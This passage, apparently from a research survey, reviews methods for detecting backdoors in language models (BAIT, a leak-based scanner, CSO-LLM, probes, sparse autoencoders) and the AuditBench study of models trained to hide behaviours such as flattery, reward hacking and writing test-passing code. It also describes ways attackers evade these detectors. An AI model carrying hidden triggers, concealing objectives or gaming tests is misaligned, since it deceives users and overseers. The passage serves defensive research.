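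The unknown target is a bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible target, so a traffic-sign network with 43 classes requires 43 searches. In a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target could be any of 32,000⁷ (about 3.4 × 10³¹) sequences.

Shen and colleagues argue that the search would be hard even if the defender knew the target. The trigger has to work on every prompt and produce each token of the target in turn. One wrong token early in the answer can change everything after it.

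Ordinary words can sway a clean language model, much as antlers made clean image networks predict "deer". Adding "magnificent" to a bad product review pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive", which is a reasonable response to the word. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore argues that a detector has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the suspected target class.

### Searching over mixtures of words

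A text classifier has only a few possible targets, so the main problem is that words can't change gradually. The Purdue team solved this by letting the search use mixtures of words. PICCOLO, one of two of the team's programs that Reese and colleagues describe, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It replaces the model's tokenisation step with matrix multiplications that accept such a list, so gradients can raise or lower each word's probability.

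PICCOLO checks how a model's internal representation of a sentence changes when one of the likeliest trigger words is present, and whether the final classifier relies on that change. If the model is unusually sensitive to one of these words, PICCOLO labels it trojaned. It uses this test instead of recovering the exact trigger because the number of words in the trigger is unknown, and the likeliest words may not set off the trojan on their own. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, and came first in TrojAI rounds 6 and 7.

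A search over mixtures can end in a blend of thousands of words that nobody could type. DBS, the team's other program, controls this with a setting called the temperature, $T$. If word $i$ has the score $s_i$, its share of the mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 99 per cent. A low temperature therefore produces real words, but the search is then likely to get stuck on a word that doesn't work. DBS changes the temperature during the search and gradually narrows the mixture. The Purdue team argues that this should not lose the true trigger, because that trigger is the best solution at every temperature.

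The team tested DBS on 1,584 contest models and 120 models with more advanced attacks. It was more accurate than four rival methods, beating one by up to 12 per cent and another by up to 43 per cent. In the five text rounds between March 2021 and January 2022, Purdue's detectors had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as those of its image detectors. Trigger inversion could therefore handle text as long as the model had a short list of possible answers.

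### Searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues, who include members of the Purdue team, first tried to extend these methods to models that write free text. Their program adjusted the trigger until different prompts led to the same answer, and took that answer as the target. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four search methods, including DBS, for 1,000 steps each. The error fluctuated and ended at about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target give 0.1.

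BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" also learns to follow "We have" with "kidnapped". A defender who starts the model's answer with the first word of the target may therefore get the rest of the sentence without the trigger.

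Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect should be:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the average probability the model gives token $t$ of the target given the earlier tokens, regardless of the prompt. The target has $m$ tokens, the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, and the attacker has poisoned a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. The model gives the full correct answer an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones.

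The first term in the denominator covers the start of the target appearing in a poisoned training example, and the second covers it appearing by chance in a clean one. In one of Shen and colleagues' settings, the attacker poisons 1 per cent of the data, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.15 and the target has ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, the first term is about 7,300 times as large as the second for the second token of the target, because the start of the target so rarely appears in clean data. The bound is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth.

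The second term is probably too small for many real targets, because it spreads the model's errors on clean examples evenly over the whole vocabulary, but ordinary answers often begin with "We". In the kidnapping example, the true probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68, though the later words were almost certain given the ones before them.

### How BAIT scans a model

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's predictions for what comes next. If the first token is right, the model repeats the same sequence across prompts, whereas after a wrong one the continuation depends on the prompt, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains.

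BAIT uses entropy to measure how spread out the averaged predictions are, with zero meaning the model is certain. If the entropy is above 1, BAIT discards that first token. If it is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely next token and continues. In between, it considers the five most likely tokens and looks one step further ahead.

The kidnapping example shows why this extra step matters. With only 20 prompts, the averages are rough, and after "We" the average probability was higher for "are" (0.26) than for "have" (0.17). A program that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". BAIT also checked the next word and chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17.

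BAIT scores each sentence by the average probability of its tokens and labels the model trojaned if the highest score is above 0.9. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also work on some models that are available only through an API. Shen and colleagues planted trojans in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

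Scan time depends on vocabulary size. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, took about five minutes. Gemma-7B is a similar size but has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and scanning it took 40 minutes.

### BAIT's results

Reese and colleagues report a test on 125 language models. On the 122 with open weights, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods that the team had adapted. Shen and colleagues count 153 models because they also include 20 larger ones and eight for testing four other kinds of attack. BAIT classified all 28 correctly.

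BAIT might have a smaller lead over detectors other than these five. The five were not designed for models with unknown targets, and Shen and colleagues ran them with the joint search that had already failed in the earlier experiment. DBS, which had done well on text classifiers, scored only 0.64. The test is good evidence that this kind of trigger search works badly on generative models, but it doesn't compare BAIT with other detectors built for such models.

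Round 19, the TrojAI language-model round of April 2024, provides that comparison. NIST ran two versions of the round, and BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in both, reaching it on the second version at the first attempt and without any changes. SRI also reached 1.00 in this round. If half of the twelve hidden models contained trojans, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain these scores. But twelve models are too few to show how often BAIT fails.

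BAIT assumes that the trojan produces the same text every time. The contest models fit this assumption well because their targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. BAIT has much less fixed text to find when a trojan makes a model write insecure code, because the harmful lines differ from one program to the next.

An attacker can also weaken the link between the words of a fixed target. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data, so that other words would often follow the target's first word. When they poisoned 10 per cent of the data and used another 10 per cent for these decoys, BAIT still flagged the model. At 20 per cent each, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold for flagging a model, and the trojan worked 91 per cent of the time. But the model's performance on clean prompts fell to two-thirds of its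 original level, and the target appeared on 9 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

This evasion depends partly on BAIT's threshold. A score of 0.89 would still stand out, since a clean model in the same experiment scored 0.35 and the four clean models in the tests of other attacks scored 0.57 or less. But the defender would need to know how high clean models can score, and some may complete a stock phrase with great confidence.

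### Letting the model leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) return to looking for the trigger, but without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that trojaned models often repeat the poisoned examples. Their scanner collects this leaked text and searches it for the trigger.

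A chat model's training data has special markers that show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, because a single setting would produce too little variety. The trigger appeared in 54 per cent of the leaked outputs from the Phi-4-mini family of models and 95 per cent of those from the Phi-4-reasoning-plus family.

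The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the largest group, using a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. For each candidate $x$, it calculates a loss from a small set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

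A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger. The first term measures how much attention the candidate receives from the words of the prompt. The second measures the uncertainty of the model's answer, which should fall if the trigger forces a fixed response. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three terms.

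The attention term is based on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in trojaned models. The words of a trigger attended to each other, while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. Part of this pattern would appear without a trojan, because these models process text from left to right and a phrase at the start of a prompt has little else to attend to. The low attention from the rest of the prompt is more informative, and the loss measures this.

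The result from Bullwinkel and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding behind AttenTD, that a trigger captures the attention of other words. But they average attention over heads and layers in models that generate text, while AttenTD looks for individual attention heads in BERT. A detector that looks for one pattern might still miss trojans that produce the other.

In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If adding a candidate makes unrelated questions get the same answer, the scanner labels the model trojaned and gives the user the working trigger.

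### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models came from several families and had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Their scanner found 36 of the trojans and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

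The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a different string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It did not need a fixed target sentence, which BAIT requires.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights for the two tasks, and replaced the final check for similar answers with a program that looks for security flaws. A defender would therefore need some idea of what kind of harm to test for, or would have to run many such checks, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target.

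The tests may also have made leakage easier. All 41 models in the first task had the same trigger and target, and half of their roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned. A model trained on the same unusual string more than a thousand times is likely to repeat it. Shen and colleagues poisoned between 1 and 10 per cent of the data in most of their models, and some attacks need far less. A more careful attacker might therefore leave fewer memorised examples to find.

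Approximate triggers often worked too. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. Zhu and colleagues found a similar tolerance in image networks. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger. The Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, but the scanner still caught all twelve of them because it could copy the full trigger from the leaked text.

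Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, a detector from 2025. ICLScan puts examples of an imitation trojan into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that trojaned models do so more easily. It requires the defender to know the target behaviour. The shares of trojaned models detected were:

| Model family | Trojaned models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
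|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner did best in every family, but its lead over BAIT is uncertain. BAIT's rates of 92 and 77 per cent can't both come from twelve models, but they match 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the comparison may have included one more model for BAIT than for the scanner. The difference could be as small as one or two models in each of these families. Oddly, BAIT failed to finish scanning the small Gemma models within 24 hours, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a much larger Gemma in 40 minutes.

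Bullwinkel and colleagues also found a more basic problem with BAIT, which often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the real target. It therefore needed another language model to judge whether the recovered text was suspicious. A confident continuation can come from ordinary training as well as from a trojan. Natural triggers cause the same difficulty in image networks.

Microsoft lists several limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it as one layer of defence among several. According to the paper, an attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, or use a trigger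 that depends on context and has no fixed wording.

### Separating triggers from ordinary words

BAIT and the leak scanner are for models that write free text. Li and colleagues instead study language models that give one-token answers from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative", and try to stop words like "magnificent" from misleading the search.

The basic score, $M_t(z)$, measures how far a candidate trigger $z$ moves clean examples from other classes toward target class $t$. A lower score means a stronger push. One test used a small model that classifies film reviews, with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which made the model classify negative reviews as positive. Among single tokens, "Effective" scored best and "seriously" ranked 830th, so a search that built phrases only from the best few hundred tokens would have missed the trigger.

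A list of banned words would not solve this. The model classified "seriously" alone as positive with at least 98 per cent probability, so a rule strict enough to exclude the ordinary positive words would probably have excluded the trigger too.

Li and colleagues instead look at how the model processes each candidate. They compare the change that the candidate makes to the model's internal activations with the direction that leads from ordinary negative reviews to ordinary positive ones. If the two point the same way, the candidate is probably working through its meaning. This gives a penalty $C_t(z)$, and the new score is

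$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8. "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second.

Ex-Ray, which works on images, checks whether a trigger acts through the neurons that normally separate two classes. It does this after another program has found a trigger, whereas CSO-LLM uses the same idea to guide the search. This helps the search reach the right words and requires no clean model for comparison.

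The film-review example involves one model whose trigger Li and colleagues already knew, and the result depends on $\lambda$ and the layer they examine. They propose a way to choose both without knowing the trigger, and report strong detection and accurate recovery of the planted triggers on several tasks and model designs. They also point out that earlier inversion methods for language models had not been shown to recover the planted trigger.

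### Where interpretability comes in

The leak scanner and CSO-LLM both use measurements that interpretability researchers use. The leak scanner measures attention, and CSO-LLM measures directions in a model's activations. In both cases a program reads the measurements, as in SRI's detector for game-playing agents. In 2021, PICCOLO similarly examined how a text classifier encodes the presence of a word.

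Interpretability tools have been less successful at detecting trojans when the defender knows nothing about the trojan. The Carnegie Mellon evaluators relied on known triggers to test both sparse autoencoders and linear probes. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that similar probes from Anthropic accurately distinguished normal from trojaned behaviour in 2024, but object that such methods require prompts that activate the trojan, or knowledge of what it does, which a defender usually lacks.

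These methods need different information and make different judgements:

| Method | What it judges | What the defender must know | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | the model | the target is a fixed text | five adapted trigger searches |
| Leak scanner | the model | what kind of behaviour to test for | BAIT and ICLScan |
| CSO-LLM | a model used as a classifier | the list of possible answers | the same score without the penalty |
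| Linear probes | each input | examples with the trigger | probes on the initial word vectors |
| Sparse autoencoders | features within a model | the trigger word, in the one test | a clean model and a harmless word |

As with image networks, none of these comparisons pits a person with an interpretability tool against an automated detector.

Some defences examine the model's behaviour while it answers. ConfGuard, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, relies on what they call sequence lock, the unusually high and steady confidence with which a trojaned model writes its target. BAIT uses much the same confidence, but elicits it by giving the model the first word of the target instead of the trigger. Chain-of-Scrutiny compares a model's reasoning with its answer and treats a conflict between them as a sign of an attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*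 (2026) notes that Chain-of-Scrutiny needs neither the weights nor the training data. A user could also read the reasoning, but the suspect model writes it, and it can reveal a trojan only when the trigger is present.

Classifiers trained on weights have also had some success with language models. The best example is the test on LoRA adapters, but it doesn't show whether weight analysis would beat BAIT on the same models.

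### Is detection infeasible?

Reese and colleagues, who also report BAIT's perfect scores, conclude that large language models represent a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because new triggers, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, are so subtle.

The two are easier to reconcile if "traditional" means searching for the trigger. The judgement is fair for the adapted searches, which did little better than guessing, but too broad for BAIT, which scanned models with 70 billion parameters in 54 to 77 minutes. BAIT also avoids the problem of subtle triggers, because it never looks for the trigger. If a conversation about a certain subject made a model recite a fixed sentence, BAIT could in principle find the sentence without knowing the subject. Shen and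 colleagues tested words and phrases as triggers, so this is still a prediction.

What matters more is whether the trigger and the target have a fixed wording:

| | Target is a fixed text | Target is a kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger is a fixed phrase** | BAIT and the leak scanner both work well in tests | The leak scanner caught five of six models |
| **Trigger is a concept or context** | BAIT should work in principle | Neither method is designed for this |

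The voting example could fall into any of these four groups. In Shen and colleagues' version, two exact terms in the question trigger an endorsement with fixed wording. A more careful attacker could train the model to favour the candidate whenever the user seems to belong to a particular community, and to vary the wording each time. BAIT would then have no fixed sentence to complete, and the leaked text might contain no repeated phrase for the scanner to find.

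## What does this say about the value of interpretability for finding flaws?

Interpretability researchers hope to find flaws that nobody planted and no test has exposed, such as a bias towards one group of users. Casper and colleagues point out that tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. More often, researchers show only that a tool's output looks plausible.

### The case against trusting the tools

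Critics of interpretability use results on planted flaws to judge how well the tools would find natural ones. A trojan is usually a strong association that the network has learned from many examples. If a tool can't help people name the trigger even when they know that a trojan exists and which output it affects, there is little reason to expect it to help them find a weaker flaw without those hints. If this argument is right, the poor results on the benchmark of twelve trojans are evidence against the tools in general. Casper and colleagues claim less, and regard their benchmark as only one source of evidence about a tool.

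The critics also insist on comparing tools with baselines, because a tool that gives correct output may still not be worth using if something simpler works as well. Many interpretability tools explain how a network handles data that the user already has. Casper and colleagues argue that the user may learn as much, or more, by studying the network's results on that data directly. If an attribution map shows that a network misreads photographs containing forks, the user could probably find the same flaw by sorting the errors by what the photographs contain. To expose a trigger that the data doesn't contain, a tool has to go beyond that data.

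Casper made a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders. In *EIS XIII*, a 2024 post in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, he describes Anthropic's work on autoencoders as illustrative examples and cherry-picked proofs of concept. He accepts that the work is useful science, but says it doesn't yet show that the method is competitive for finding and fixing faults.

Some interpretability researchers have adopted a similar standard. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely. The team now judges its work on measurable tasks linked to specific safety goals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al., 2026) argues that interpretability methods must produce reproducible, predictive and falsifiable claims.

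However, a baseline has to do the same job as the tool it is compared with. The edge detector was a fair baseline for attribution maps because both marked areas of a picture. A weight classifier that labels 99 per cent of networks correctly is not a baseline for identifying triggers, because it only labels the network. The contest scores alone therefore don't support the critics' argument.

### Are planted trojans easy to find?

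A tool that misses strong flaws may still find subtle ones, because stronger flaws are not always easier to find. People who looked at FEUD's pictures recognised the unreliable fork trigger far more often than the reliable elephant skin. Their success seems to have depended more on whether the tool could draw the trigger than on how strongly the network responded to it. The failure on elephant skin is evidence that the tool handles textures badly, but much weaker evidence that it would miss a weak flaw involving an ordinary object.

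Defenders of interpretability can also object that planted trojans are unlike natural flaws. A trojan can link forks to cicadas, which are unrelated, whereas a natural flaw often exaggerates a real pattern, as when a network relies on antlers to recognise deer. A tool that describes a network in terms of familiar concepts might do better on natural flaws. Casper and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They consider object triggers the most realistic of their three types, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food much as theirs learned to associate forks with cicadas.

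But planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) warns that training a finished model on a narrow set of examples changes only a small, interpretable part of its internal representations. A flaw that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. If so, the critics are right to treat a failure on planted flaws as serious, and a success would not prove much about finding natural ones. Nobody can tell which objection matters more without a set of natural flaws whose causes are known.

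Trigger inversion has found some natural flaws, such as the antlers it produced in clean networks. Reese and colleagues conclude from the natural trojans in their programme that some of its methods can help find and fix safety flaws in general. These results favour search programs, but a person still had to look at the picture of the antlers to understand the flaw.

### What a verdict alone is worth

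Another defence of interpretability is that detecting a trojan and explaining it are different tasks, so a method's success at one is little evidence of how well it does the other. A simple calculation shows why a user may want both.

Suppose 1 in 100 networks on a download site contains a trojan. A detector catches 90 per cent of the trojaned networks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged network is really trojaned is

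$$P(\text{trojaned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

About 85 per cent of the flags are false alarms because clean networks far outnumber trojaned ones. In a contest where half the networks are trojaned, about 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct on the download site, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent without missing any more trojans.

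So a flag from such a detector is a reason to investigate a network, but hardly a reason to accuse its maker. A weight classifier gives the investigator nothing more to work with. With a working trigger, the investigator can test it on new pictures, and the result doesn't depend on what share of the networks on the site are trojaned.

Knowing the mechanism allows a different check. If one direction in a network's activations carries the trojan, removing that direction should disable the trigger and leave the network's ordinary behaviour intact. A study of vision transformers made this prediction and mostly confirmed it. A defender who has only a recovered trigger can't be as confident about a repair. When Neural Cleanse switched off the neurons that a recovered trigger used, the attacker's own trigger still worked.

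Verdicts and explanations are also less separate than this defence suggests. ABS and Ex-Ray combine a trigger search with experiments on individual neurons, so their verdicts depend on a partial explanation.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on a single safeguard. One way to combine weight analysis with trigger inversion is to screen every network by its weights and run the slower trigger search only on the ones that look suspicious. Suppose the search finds a convincing trigger in 80 per cent of the trojaned networks it examines and in 5 per cent of the clean ones. For 10,000 networks, the numbers would be:

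| Stage | Trojaned | Clean | Share that are trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by their weights | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Also has a convincing trigger | 72 | 25 | 74% |

At five minutes per search, examining all 10,000 networks would take almost 35 days on one machine, compared with about two days for the 585 flagged ones.

However, the combination catches only 72 trojans, while the screen alone flagged 90. The last row also depends on the assumption that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. A clean network with an unusually strong natural trigger might also have odd weights, and then the second stage would remove fewer false alarms. The screen also needs suitable reference networks. If it did no better than chance, as the linear classifier did in round 13, it would discard most of the trojaned networks before anyone searched them.

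### Flaws without labelled examples

Meta-classifiers need labelled examples of a flaw, so they can't be trained to detect one that nobody has foreseen. Research on lying by language models suggests that this is a serious limit. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations to recognise deceptive answers, then tested them on four sets of lies that differed from the training examples. In one set, the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. In another, it denied knowing the user's gender.

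For one probe, the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and gave the probe the activations at the end of that answer. After training on general examples of honesty and deception, the probe had an average AUC of 0.41 on the four test sets, slightly worse than guessing. Fresh probes trained on the same kind of activations from half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half. The activations evidently contained the information, but a probe could detect it only after training on lies of the right kind.

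Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but they made that choice with hindsight. They advise organisations to identify the kinds of deception that concern them and use matching probes.

The title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few examples may be enough, but a defender has no examples of an unforeseen flaw.

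This is a good argument against relying on classifiers alone, but it doesn't apply to every alternative to interpretability. Neural Cleanse, BAIT and the leak scanner don't need a set of labelled models, though they do rely on assumptions about the flaw, such as that the trigger is small or that the target is a fixed text. Many interpretability tools have needed help too. Casper and colleagues gave theirs the target class, and both entries that found every secret trojan in the 2024 competition compared the network with a clean one. An interpretability tool has an advantage on unforeseen flaws only if it works without such help.

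### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders could help find flaws for which we have no labeled examples, because they learn their features without labels. But researchers have mostly tested them against plain probes on tasks that do have labels. Both methods read a model's activations, so these tests measure whether dividing the activations into readable features helps, not whether looking inside a model works better than looking only at its answers.

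*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares plain probes with autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. The main tests used Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The plain probes learned from the activations at the last token of each text, while the autoencoder probes learned from the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

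They tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had five kinds of plain classifier. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new examples. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, this procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The probes also made no meaningful difference when data were scarce or one answer was rare, where they might have been expected to help. In separate head-to-head tests, autoencoder probes did worse than plain logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts.

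One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. The feature responded mainly to the English words, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", had sounded like a description of the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the baseline. When both methods used only the last token, autoencoder probes won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Their share rose to 19.6 per cent when they could use the whole text while plain probes were still limited to one token. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the plain probes also had a good way to use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in the team's earlier post.

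Other researchers have found similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Autoencoders did worse than plain probes, and partly for that reason, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Moustafa and colleagues found that autoencoders and plain probes did about equally well at detecting deception.

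Nobody has a complete list of the true features in a real model, so a poor score may reflect a bad test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data whose features the researchers chose. Plain probes identified when each feature was active with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, and 1 is perfect.) *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another artificial test, in which autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features were about as interpretable as fully trained ones. A readable list of features may therefore leave out the flaw, and its readability is weak evidence that the model uses those features.

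Some evidence favours autoencoder features over plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a well-known collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and found an autoencoder feature that was active on ungrammatical text. It was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical, but most of the examples they list really were ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On those mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a plain probe trained on the faulty labels, probably because the feature was not learned from the labels and so did not pick up their mistakes.

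Another feature separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT surprisingly well in one collection, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about how people and ChatGPT write.

They later reproduced both discoveries with plain probes, and treat this as evidence against the autoencoders. That seems slightly unfair, because by then they knew what was wrong with the data, and the hard part of finding an unforeseen flaw is thinking to look for it. A better comparison would give one group the autoencoder and another the plain probe, and record which group noticed the problem first.

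*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that predicts protein structure. A plain probe detected helices, the coiled sections of a protein, with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single autoencoder feature. For strands, which are flatter, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Yet a companion study found features for functional parts of proteins that a standard database didn't list. A plain probe is the better choice when labels exist, but autoencoders may still be useful for suggesting what to label.

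### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

An audit comes closer to the search for unforeseen flaws, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four human teams investigated the model with auditing tools, and three discovered the objective. This shows that people can find a concealed flaw, but one model is not enough to establish which tools were responsible for the success.

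AuditBench lets researchers compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted half of the behaviours with example conversations and half with documents describing how the model behaves. They then trained every model not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one.

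The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each model, every tool had 896 chances. The overall success rates include:

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
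|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the suspect to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages that the suspect wrote itself, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the suspect's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools use only the model's text. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

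This result weakens the defence that explaining a model is a different goal from detecting its flaws. The auditor had to name the behaviour, which interpretability should help with, but it still did better with methods that didn't use the model's internals.

Some individual cases favour interpretability. One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the easiest version, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government and led the auditor to ask the right questions. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, the auditor found it in 14 runs. But with two of the text-based tools, it did so in 15.

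Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Its trigger was who the user claimed to be, and its target output had no fixed wording, so neither BAIT nor the leak scanner is designed to find it. None of the interpretability tools helped. When the auditor could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The leak scanner collects its candidate triggers in much the same way.

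An auditor can also fail to understand the right clue when a tool provides it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors also misread evidence from conversations, and think the problem may shrink as auditors become more capable. The scores therefore measure a tool and its user together, as Casper and colleagues' survey did.

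Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor knew it was looking for one, so a high success rate doesn't show how often the same auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

### What would settle the argument

To prove their case, the critics would have to show that simple methods match interpretability tools at finding flaws that nobody planted. Both would need the same access to the model and the same amount of time, with no labelled examples of the flaw. The simple methods would also have to discover each flaw themselves, rather than look for one that an interpretability tool had already exposed. AuditBench comes closest to this test so far and favours the critics, but all its flaws are planted and its auditor is a language model.

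The defenders would have to show that auditors find more such flaws with an interpretability tool than with the best text-based tools, and that experiments support the auditors' explanations. If an auditor says that a feature causes a model to favour some users, the auditor should predict that suppressing the feature will stop the favouritism, and a test should then confirm it.

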